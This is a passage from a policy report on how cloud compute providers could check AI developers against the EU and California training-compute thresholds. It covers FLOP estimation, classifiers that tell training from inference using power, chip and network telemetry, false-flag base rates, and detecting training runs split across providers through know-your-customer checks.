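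Providers can also use the rate to rule customers out. Erben and colleagues report that state-of-the-art training runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely to exceed a year. At 34% utilisation, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within a year takes about 9,400 H100s, and reaching 10²⁵ takes about 940. Providers checking for either threshold could therefore ignore most customers with far fewer H100s than it requires, except those they suspect of using several accounts or providers.

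The revoked US executive order required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second and a sufficiently fast network. That is roughly 100,000 H100s working in 16-bit numbers, which could reach the order's training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 34 days at 34% utilisation. Heim and colleagues noted that this rule would miss some clusters capable of frontier training. At the same utilisation, a cluster less than a tenth of that size could reach the training threshold within a year.

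### The thresholds in law

The EU and California have written compute thresholds into law, and the EU's guidelines add a lower one for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. The last column of the table applies the worked example to each threshold.

| Threshold | Source | What it marks | H100s needed for 90 days at 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | European Commission guidelines | A general-purpose AI model | About 38 |
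| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | A general-purpose model presumed to pose systemic risk | About 3,800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | A frontier model | About 38,000 |

The lowest threshold corresponds to a model with about one billion parameters, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. A compute provider could hardly investigate every customer with 38 chips, so only the two higher thresholds are realistic triggers for monitoring.

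The developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These rules became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The developer must give notice within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will. Erben and colleagues suggest treating the developer as knowing this once it makes its final commitment of resources, which usually happens between a few days and two weeks before training starts. A cloud provider would normally have the order by then, so its capacity estimate would be ready to compare with the notification.

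Ansari reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold in about 20 months. Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, that people expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months.

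The AI Act allows the Commission to update the threshold but contains no automatic formula. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but two months later Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would let providers concentrate on fewer, larger customers, because a run of that size needs about ten times as much hardware as one at 10²⁵. Providers could also use the same cut-off for the EU and California.

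### How developers may estimate their compute

The European Commission lets developers count compute by any method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Its guidelines describe two methods.

The hardware-based method uses the same formula a compute provider would use. In one example, a model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, the Commission puts the total at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

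The architecture-based method works from the model's design and needs no information about chips. For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in every step, the formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The forward step takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the backward step takes about four, for a total of about six. For models that use only some of their parameters at each step, Erben and colleagues count only the active ones.

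They tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. It gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 34% utilisation, these would have needed about 80 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within the usual length of such a run.

A compute provider can't use the architecture-based method on its own, because it doesn't know the number of parameters or tokens. A regulator could therefore use the provider's records as a separate check, comparing the developer's architecture-based figure with the provider's hardware-based one.

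The comparison would catch only large discrepancies. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. The comparison would therefore detect a developer that reported a tenth of its true compute, but probably not one that reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵. The 30% margin adds uncertainty near the threshold, because any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ could belong to a model that had passed 10²⁵.

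### What the count misses

The two EU thresholds and California's apply to individual models, but a provider measures the total compute a customer uses. If the customer in the chatbot example trained nine equal-sized models one after another, the provider would record about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but each model would have used about 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the higher EU threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that the developer tell the provider how it divided the compute, and that the provider check this against its readings. Network records would help if the models had trained at the same time on groups of nodes with no connection between them. If the models had trained in sequence on the same nodes, the provider would have to recognise where one run ended and the next began.

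The legal definition of training compute also differs from what a chip counter records. The European Commission tells developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but then makes several exceptions:

| Developers should count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
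| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples they later discard | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of earlier models whose weights they combine or build on | Training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers |

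A provider's total may be too high because it includes experiments and tests, or too low because some of the compute that counts was used elsewhere. For example, a developer may have bought access to another company's model to generate training data, and the developer's compute provider would have no record of that work.

Under the rule on generated data, some inference counts toward training compute. If a developer has a model write 100 samples and keeps the best 10 for training, it must count the compute for all 100. A provider that correctly classified the job as inference would therefore leave out compute that the law includes. Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate data, since developers can reuse the data and an auditor can't easily tell which model produced it, but they acknowledged that the AI Act lists generating data among the activities to count.

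Similar problems arise when developers build on existing models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one. They would count only the largest model's training compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, while the Commission's rule seems to require the sum, 10²⁶ FLOP. Under either method, a provider that hosted only the final step would see a small fraction of the total.

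Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute provider could measure the compute used for the modification, but it would need the original developer's training compute figure to know whether the rule applied.

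Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Here, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the software adjusts the model's weights according to how well they did. Much of the computation goes into producing these attempts, so it resembles inference, and it uses the chips inefficiently. *EngGPT2* reports utilisation well below 10% for the later stages of training, and attributes this to step-by-step text generation, frequent synchronisation, evaluation and small batches.

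A provider that applied 34% to these stages would overestimate the compute by a factor of more than three. If it mistook them for inference, it would leave them out, even though they change the model's parameters and count under the law. Neither mistake would have mattered much for EngGPT2, whose final stages took only about 4,000 chip-hours, but developers of reasoning models may use far more chip-hours on them.

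The count excludes ordinary inference by design. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none attaches a duty to inference compute. This exclusion matters more now that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. If two customers ran the same model, one with a hundred times as much compute per question, the training total would be the same for both.

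A compute provider could measure inference with the same formula. Heim and colleagues regard the amount of inference compute as a sign of how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work, which could help a regulator judge how much harm a dangerous model might do. But the regulator would first have to decide how much inference justifies a check, and whether to measure it per question, per customer or per model.

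## How can a provider tell training from inference and other work?

A provider can often tell from the outside what kind of job its chips are doing. A large training run makes thousands of chips work in sync, while the chips behind a chatbot respond to requests as users send them.

### How the jobs differ physically

Rahman and Tajdari point out that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because it adds a backward pass to the forward pass that inference needs. A provider can't apply this ratio directly, though, because it doesn't know how much text the customer has processed.

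A provider can look for the rhythm of a training run, which repeats the same step over and over. Chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they wait for each other's results. In a large run they all do this together, about once a second, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper about reducing these swings, reports that large training clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a drop of only about 30%, based on published measurements. The size of the drop probably depends on the hardware and on how well the software overlaps calculation with communication.

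The swings are large enough to show up on the power grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a regular cycle of about 0.4 Hz, or one every two and a half seconds, in a year of grid readings from the US utility Dominion. Observers first mistook it for a stability problem. This is good evidence that the rhythm of training can be detected outside the laboratory, although a reading taken so far from the chips can't show which customer caused it.

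Inference is less regular than training. Software that serves a chatbot processes many requests together, adding new ones and dropping finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) adds that inference may run on smaller groups of synchronised servers, which makes its power swings smaller. Fine-tuning has a regular cycle because, like full training, it updates weights in repeated steps. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, this cycle is usually slower than that of full training, but the two ranges overlap. The number of chips and the length of the job probably distinguish the two better.

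When training updates a model's weights, the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power draw dips. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip distinguished training more clearly than anything else in their recordings. Watching the weights change in the chip's memory would give the most direct evidence, but Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that providers had no way to do this.

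The table lists the main signs, most of which come from Heim and colleagues, with some cases in which each could mislead a provider.

| Reading | Large training run | Serving a chatbot | When it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw, second by second | Regular cycle | Irregular | Some bulk inference is regular too |
| Chip activity, hour by hour | Fairly constant | Follows demand | A fully loaded service is also constant |
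| Traffic between nodes | Repeated patterns among the same chips | Usually smaller groups | Very large models need several nodes to answer |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Little | Steady requests and answers | A company may run inference for its own use |
| Number format | Often short, less precise numbers | Often short, less precise numbers | Separates AI from most scientific computing, but not training from inference |

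A provider can rarely tell training from other work using a single snapshot of a chip's activity. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 test configurations that involved no training and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each piece of data it fetched from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the result fell within the range for training. Processing a long prompt, for example, can load a chip in almost the same way as a training step. They concluded that a classifier has to track how the readings change over time.

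### The classification process

Heim and colleagues' process starts with the provider's list of configurations that could efficiently train a frontier model. Customers who rent anything else need no further attention, but the provider can tell little from a listed configuration about what a customer is doing. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 GPUs that can run either training or inference.

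Next, the provider records readings from known jobs to use as examples. Full-scale tests would tie up hardware that customers would otherwise pay for, so a provider would probably have to simulate the largest jobs. Customers who declare a training run could supply more examples, if the provider has good reason to believe them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool their examples. They also mention public datasets from Google and Alibaba that researchers can use to develop classifiers.

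The provider derives a test from these examples. The simplest kind is a set of fixed limits, such as a minimum number of chips, near-constant activity for several days and very little internet traffic. The provider can instead train a machine-learning classifier on the examples. In Rahman and Tajdari's comparison, a simple linear method was right 89.8% of the time on their data and the best method 98.2%, which suggests that training a classifier is worth the effort. But fixed limits are easier to explain to a customer who disputes the result, and a provider could use both.

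The provider only then turns to individual customers, verifying each one's identity and asking for a declaration, which may cover the whole reservation or each large job. Once the hardware is in use, the provider runs the classifier automatically and compares the result with the declaration. For the customer that ordered 32,768 chips to serve a chatbot, the provider would expect activity to rise and fall with demand over the day. Weeks of constant activity and regular exchanges among all 4,096 nodes would not fit that use. Staff would then investigate, perhaps taking more detailed readings before contacting the customer. They would also review cases in which the classifier was unsure.

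Much of this would extend existing practice. According to Heim and colleagues, providers often use such readings already to understand what customers run and to improve their services. The new work would be labelling the readings and testing the classifier. The provider mainly needs to find training among customers who declared something else, because a customer who has declared a large training run has nothing to hide about the kind of job.

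### What the experiments found

Early policy papers relied on a result from 2022. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released labelled readings from 3,430 jobs on a cluster at MIT, including processor activity, memory use and temperature. The jobs used ten types of neural network, designed for images, language or graph data. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers trained on these readings reached 95% accuracy.

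People sometimes read too much into that figure. Ansari, for example, describes it as accuracy "in identifying AI training", but the labels were the ten network types, so the classifiers learned to identify which kind of model was running, not to tell training from inference. Heim and colleagues had other doubts, because researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations and with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. The work showed that routine readings contain useful information about a job, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

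Rahman and Tajdari tested the right question directly. They took nine readings once a second from Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic to and from the chip. Any recent Nvidia GPU supplies these without slowing the job. They used nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip, and recorded 1,404 runs:

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
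|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Image and language models, fine-tuning, models of up to 70 billion parameters on several GPUs |
| Inference | 352 | Language models of up to 671 billion parameters, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle chips |

They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power, how much the power varied and how regularly it repeated. A random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not, with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows.

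The version proposed for practical use has two stages. The first uses all the features to separate AI from other work. The second uses the shape and rhythm of the readings to separate training from inference. It ignores the absolute levels of power and memory, which differ between chips and between models, so it should work better on unfamiliar models.

The classifier was also accurate on workloads and GPU models that were missing from its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari held out one ordinary workload at a time, average accuracy on the held-out workload was 97.6%. When they held out one GPU model at a time, accuracy stayed above 99% on all nine. The training data had to be varied, however. Classifiers trained on data from a single consumer card were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

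On a bare-metal server, however, the customer controls the software that reports these readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores estimating a GPU's activity from timing and memory measurements that don't depend on its built-in counters. A provider could also measure from outside the server, where the customer's software has no access.

Gargiulo and Kulp took the second approach. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. The AI recordings covered 17 openly available language models. A classifier sorted the recordings into the three classes with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Labelling every recording as training would have been 55% accurate.

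The inference jobs in this test were unusually similar to the training jobs. The model processed prompts in batches of the same size as in training and never generated an answer word by word. This made the test harder in one respect, because both jobs ran the same forward pass. But a real chatbot spends much of its time generating answers, and the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would label that work.

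Putting a probe on every chip in a 32,768-chip cluster would be expensive. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still reached about 95% when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so a cheaper sensor might be enough. But the reduced rate is about 38,000 readings a second, far more than ordinary building meters take.

Measuring a whole facility requires much less equipment. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues supplied the error rates that Ansari had found missing, using a single meter on a simulated data centre. Their method divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. It then looks for an oscillation that persists across frames and changes frequency only slowly. The frequency can change because one slow chip, overheating or network congestion can alter the pace of a real training run. A simpler test for a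 fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly regular runs, but only 23% when the pace varied considerably.

The more flexible method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs and raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings in which inference was the main job. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a per-minute average would not show the signal at all. All these results come from simulated data. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real service. If real inference is more regular than they assume, the false-alarm rate will be higher.

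Network records have had the most realistic test. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used records from the switches of a production cluster run with Huawei Cloud. The records give the sender, receiver, size and timing of each transfer, but the method does not read the content. Chips that exchange data belong to the same job, so the software first groups those that do. It then uses the provider's map of the cluster to add the connections inside each server, which the switches can't register. From one minute of records, it identified 19 training jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the teams running the jobs confirmed the result.

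The method can also reconstruct the steps of a run, because each step ends with a burst of traffic as the chips combine their results. On a job with 1,024 GPUs, the reconstructed timeline was within 0.3% of the one from the job's own logs. Huawei wanted to find network faults and studied only training jobs, so the study doesn't show how often inference would produce a similar pattern. But it does show that a provider can get a detailed picture of a training run without access to the customer's servers.

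The three 2026 experiments on distinguishing training from inference also tested deliberately disguised workloads. The disguises lowered detection in some cases and made training slower or less efficient.

### How much a flag is worth

High accuracy doesn't mean that most flags are correct. Suppose that providers check 1,000 large reservations whose customers declared something other than training, and that 10 of them are in fact training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. If the same rates applied to whole reservations, the result would be:

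- correct flags: 98.9% of 10, or about 10
- false flags: 3.06% of 990, or about 30

Only a quarter of the 40 flags would be correct. Yet in the experiment, 97.4% of the windows flagged as training really were training. The difference is that training made up 62% of the runs in the experiment and makes up 1% of the reservations in the example. The rarer undeclared training is, the less a flag is worth:

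| Undeclared training runs per 1,000 reservations | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Even in the first row, the classifier would narrow 1,000 reservations to about 32 that need a closer look. That is useful if the provider then asks the customer about them, but it would be a poor basis for an automatic report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues likewise warned that even the 5% error rate implied by the earlier 95% result might be too high.

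The example also applies the published rates to customers, although they are rates for 30-second windows. A 90-day reservation contains about 259,000 such windows. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a customer who never trained anything would produce nearly 8,000 false flags per chip. A provider that acted on a single suspicious window would flag everyone. It would have the same problem if it judged chips one by one, because at any moment about 1,000 of the 32,768 chips serving the chatbot would look as if they were training.

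The provider can improve on this by combining windows, of which there are 120 in an hour. If errors occurred at random, an ordinary inference job would produce about four false flags an hour and a training run about 119 correct ones, so the provider could easily tell them apart. But errors are unlikely to be random, because a customer whose normal work resembles training will run similar work all day. In the worst case, all the false flags come from the 3% of customers with such work, and the 30 false flags in the example remain however long the provider watches. The true figure for a provider that combines windows sensibly is probably between zero and 30, but no published experiment gives an error rate per customer.

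Kimpson and colleagues come closest. At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording, a data centre that only ran inference would set off about three alarms a day. They added up the evidence from successive recordings and raised an alarm only when inference was very unlikely to have produced the total. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms. If a provider achieved that rate on real reservations, it would raise one or two false flags in the example instead of 30. Their calculation assumes that errors in different recordings are independent, which held in the simulation but may not hold in a real data centre.

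A provider can also demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability for each window, and they expect a cloud company to set a high threshold to avoid bothering legitimate customers. An inspector looking for secret training might use the same classifier with a lower threshold and accept more false flags.

### From the test bench to a production cluster

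None of the experiments has measured how well a provider can tell training from inference on thousands of real chips, which is what a regulator would most like to know.

| Experiment | Largest hardware | Training against inference? | Source of the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* | University cluster | No | Chips and processors |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2,880 GPUs | No | Network switches |
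| Rahman and Tajdari | 8 GPUs | Yes | Chips |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 GPU | Yes | Power cable |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | Yes | Simulated power meter |

Training should be easier to detect at larger scale. If 10,000 chips speed up and slow down together, their combined power swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, but if they fluctuate independently, most of the fluctuations cancel out and the total grows only with the square root of the number of chips, or 100-fold. The regular signal of training should therefore stand out more in a big cluster. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of a single older GPU by only about 0.4%, partly because one chip has no others to wait for. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates for multi-GPU training were all at least 99.6%, which also suggests that scale helps, though eight GPUs are far fewer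 than 10,000.

Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements by Patel and colleagues (2023) in Microsoft's Azure data centres, where training and inference had systematically different power patterns. Inference used less power on average, but some individual jobs may not follow these patterns.

Power readings in production are less reliable than those from a test bench. In Meta's cluster, Ardestani and colleagues found that readings from the racks' power supplies were consistently too high, so they corrected the readings using sensors on the electrical panels that feed several racks. These panels would be a practical place for a provider to measure, because each covers far fewer chips than a facility meter, and measuring there takes far fewer sensors than putting one on every chip. Some data centres will install equipment that smooths power swings to protect the grid, and there the provider would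 have to measure between that equipment and the chips.

Heim and colleagues expect the signs of training to change as developers adopt new model designs and use their chips more efficiently, so a provider would have to keep updating its classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's results on unfamiliar GPUs are reassuring about new hardware, but they cover only Nvidia chips. None of these experiments tested Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, although both companies supply frontier developers. Until someone does, a provider that uses its own chips should assume it needs its own labelled examples.

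A large cluster also runs many jobs at once. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, one main job used 90% of the power available for AI work, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The method worked well on that mixture. With several jobs of similar size behind one meter, it could still detect a rhythm but couldn't be used to tell which job produced the rhythm, or whether that job was large enough to matter. A provider could separate the jobs by using network records to find which chips work together, as Jiang and colleagues did, and then examining each group's power draw. This combination seems promising for bare-metal clusters because neither measurement depends on the customer's software, but nobody has published a test of it.

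Bulk inference may be the hardest ordinary work to classify. Some companies dedicate a pool of servers to processing prompts, and developers run models over thousands of test questions without any user waiting for an answer. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such work repeats the same passes and transfers, so its power readings may resemble those of training. Encouragingly, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier could usually distinguish similar inference jobs from training. But it used readings from an individual chip, which show the dip in power during the weight update. A facility meter that reads power twice a second would probably miss a dip that short.

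Rahman and Tajdari also list real chatbot traffic, from services with many simultaneous users, among the gaps in their data. This matters for the base-rate example because most large customers would probably declare that they run such services. A provider could fill the gap more easily than an academic team because it already has these customers.

### When one job is both training and inference

Reinforcement learning involves both inference, when the model attempts a task, and training, when its weights are updated afterwards. Heim and colleagues place it under "enhancement", a stage between training and deployment that also includes fine-tuning. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp had a category for it among the workloads in their experiments, so their accuracy figures don't show how a classifier would label such a job.

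In a reinforcement learning job, a classifier might correctly label most 30-second windows as inference and a few as training. The provider would still have to decide how to classify the whole job. A majority vote would label it inference, even though its purpose is to change the model and the law counts its compute as training. A rule that labeled any job with a weight update as training would classify reinforcement learning correctly, but it would also apply to a company that mostly serves a model and occasionally fine-tunes it on the same chips.

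Reinforcement learning may also be divided between nodes. If some nodes generate attempts and others update the weights, the first group will look like inference servers and the second like a fairly small training run. But the attempts must reach the nodes that update the weights, and the new weights must come back, so a provider that groups chips by their network traffic should find a single job. It might also notice that the cluster generates a lot of text and sends little of it to outside users. Both signs follow from how reinforcement learning works, but nobody has measured how reliable they are.

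For these jobs, a provider would do better to report a mixture than to choose between two labels. It could estimate the shares of time spent generating attempts and updating weights, and ask the customer to explain the rest.

### Cryptocurrency mining as a precedent

Heim and colleagues note that providers already use customer and usage records to detect fraud and abuse. Detecting cryptocurrency mining is the closest technical parallel to classifying AI workloads, because an intruder can mine on someone else's hardware and leave the owner with the bill, and because mining software repeats the same kind of calculation for hours.

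Researchers have detected cryptocurrency mining with methods much like those for detecting AI training. Rahman and Tajdari describe work by Gangwal and colleagues (2019), who found hidden mining using processors' performance counters and the same type of classifier, a random forest. Gargiulo and Kulp point to MagTracer (Xiao and colleagues, 2023), which detects mining on hijacked GPUs from the magnetic signals they give off. Both detectors use physical traces of the job, so they don't have to read the owner's data.

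The parallel with mining supports the technical idea better than it supports any particular error rate, because the detectors are research systems. Their results don't show how many miners a cloud company catches in practice or how many customers it wrongly suspects. Mining is also easier to detect than undeclared training. A customer who has been hacked wants the provider to find the intruder and will usually help, whereas a customer hiding a training run will not. And mining rarely resembles the customer's expected work, while undeclared training may run on the same chips, with the same model, as the declared inference.

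## How could providers work together?

When a developer divides a training run among several providers, each provider sees only its own part, which looks like the work of an ordinary large customer. Better workload classification at any one provider doesn't solve this, because even a perfect classifier would find only a run below the threshold. To detect the full run, someone has to combine the records of competing providers.

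### What banking learned about structuring

A bank customer who wants to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit might deposit $9,000 at one bank on Monday and $9,000 at another on Tuesday, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim write that regulators didn't enforce the reporting rule between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, and also to more evasion by customers. If compute follows the same pattern, structuring will become common only once somebody enforces a threshold, so a lack of known cases today is weak evidence that it won't become a problem.

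Congress made structuring a crime in 1986 and extended the offence in the Patriot Act of 2001. Structuring means splitting deposits to avoid a bank report, and it is illegal even if the money was earned legally. Splitting a training run, by contrast, makes it harder to notice but does not change the developer's legal duties, because the EU and California count all the compute used to train a model, wherever the training took place.

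Compute should be easier to trace than cash in one respect, because the parts of a training run must be connected, whereas two deposits need not be. A later stage needs the weights from the earlier one, and parts that run at the same time must exchange updates.

### A proposal for detecting it

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It sets out assumptions, describes a method and argues that the method would catch each kind of structuring Seferis and Fist could think of. They didn't test it on real or simulated customer records, so nobody knows how many split runs it would find or how many innocent customers it would flag.

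The argument depends on five assumptions, some of them safer than others:

| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | Plausible for a whole run, but more providers could host a small part of one |
| Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, power, traffic and chip activity without reading code or data | Mostly true, though bare-metal servers hide much of the chip activity |
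| KYC tells each provider which customer runs which job | True of honest customers; others can fake some of their details |
| Providers report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body | Only partly in place, as Seferis and Fist acknowledge |
| A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months | Well supported, since most large runs take only a few months |

Given the last assumption, Seferis and Fist would count the method as a success if it forced an evasive developer to spread a secret training run over three years or more, because the frontier of AI would have advanced by then. The method doesn't have to make secret training impossible.

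The method starts by classifying individual jobs. If the customer declares a job as training, the provider accepts that. For any other job, the provider compares three figures with fixed limits: the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the speed of the connections between nodes. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as "potentially training". The limit for total operations is set low because the job may be part of a larger workload. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴, which about 380 H100s would perform in 90 days at 34% utilisation.

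The next step brings together all of one customer's jobs that might be training. The method looks at every period between the start of the first job and the end of the last, and does three sums:

1. It adds up jobs that followed one another.
2. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. It adds up combinations of the two.

If any total reaches the legal threshold, or if the customer is computing fast enough to reach it within three to four years, the result is "to-be-inspected". Otherwise it is "benign".

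If a customer rents 38,000 H100s for 30 days from each of three providers in turn, each provider records only a third of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A body that held all three records would add them up and ask the customer what it used the chips for.

The speed test is much stricter than the test of total compute. Its limit is only about 3,100 H100s, which would need three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The chatbot order of 32,768 chips is about ten times that limit, so the method would flag it even if the customer had told the truth. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer training runs, and they expect the added burden to be modest because few companies can afford frontier training. But many more companies can afford 3,100 H100s. The roughly 10 million H100-equivalents outside the five frontier developers at the end of 2025 could in theory form about 3,200 clusters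 of that size. The method therefore seems most useful as a first filter, after which inspectors could use the power and network classifiers to choose which flagged cases to inspect.

### When the method fails

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job can only add activity to it, because the arithmetic that training requires has to happen somewhere. The argument is convincing for total compute but less so for traffic between sites, because newer training methods need to send far less of it.

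Seferis and Fist think only one kind of structuring could defeat the method: a run whose parts train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. Without that exchange, the method gives no grounds for adding up jobs that ran at the same time. The problem would be worse if the parts could also be small. Experiments have already cut communication about 500-fold, but Seferis and Fist point out that the models in those experiments had at most a billion parameters and trained on only four servers of eight chips each.

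They expect that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a visible trace at frontier scale. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a site that sent out an update of that size once an hour would transmit about 1.6 petabytes over an 80-day run. A provider could see that much traffic on its network, and the regular timing would help distinguish it from ordinary transfers. Kryś and colleagues are less optimistic. They think customers could probably mask the pattern, and that detection will be difficult unless providers share information, because each provider sees only its own end of the connection. They also warn that work on KYC and workload monitoring is not keeping up with the training methods.

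Better algorithms weaken the method more gradually. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limits. The method also can't help against someone who removes the safety training from an openly available model, because that takes very little compute.

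Heim and colleagues argue that large-scale structuring would be hard in any case, because a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part of a next-generation run below it, and there may not be that many with enough chips. The argument is persuasive for a run far above the threshold, but much weaker for one that only just exceeds it. It also weakens as the number of large providers grows.

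### How KYC links the records

Providers can add up a customer's jobs only if they know that the jobs belong to the same customer. Two providers may have contracts with companies that have different names, addresses and directors but the same owner. The providers would identify the shared owner through know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Egan and Heim adapt a checklist from banking. The provider collects a corporate customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of directors and senior managers. It also identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The US definition they use covers anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. For each of these people, the provider records a full name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number, and checks the details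 against public registers.

Ownership registers are less help than Egan and Heim hoped in 2023. The two expected a new US rule to make companies disclose their owners to the Treasury from January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A provider would have to ask many customers directly who owns them, and AI has made false documents easier to produce. Heim and colleagues mention websites that claim to generate convincing photographs of fake IDs.

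Compute providers have few very large customers, which makes up for some of this. In 2022, US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules, largely because they must check so many people. A compute provider could reserve its most thorough checks for a few dozen companies, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team anyway. Smaller customers may grow, so Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would give the provider time to complete its checks before a customer crossed it. To catch customers who split their use among several companies to stay below the threshold, the warnings should count the combined use of all companies with the same beneficial owner.

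Resellers make it less clear who is using the compute and who should report it. If a small cloud company rents chips to a hyperscaler, which rents them on to an AI developer, the small company's records list the hyperscaler as the customer. A regulator may count the job twice if both companies report it, and will miss it if each leaves the reporting to the other. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone to whom a customer sublets its compute. The US government's 2024 proposal for customer checks also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. A simple solution would be for every record to name the final user and for the company closest to that user to report the job.

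### Forms of cooperation

Providers could cooperate in several ways, and not all of them would involve exchanging customer records.

| Form | What providers share | Could it reveal a split run? | Risk to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
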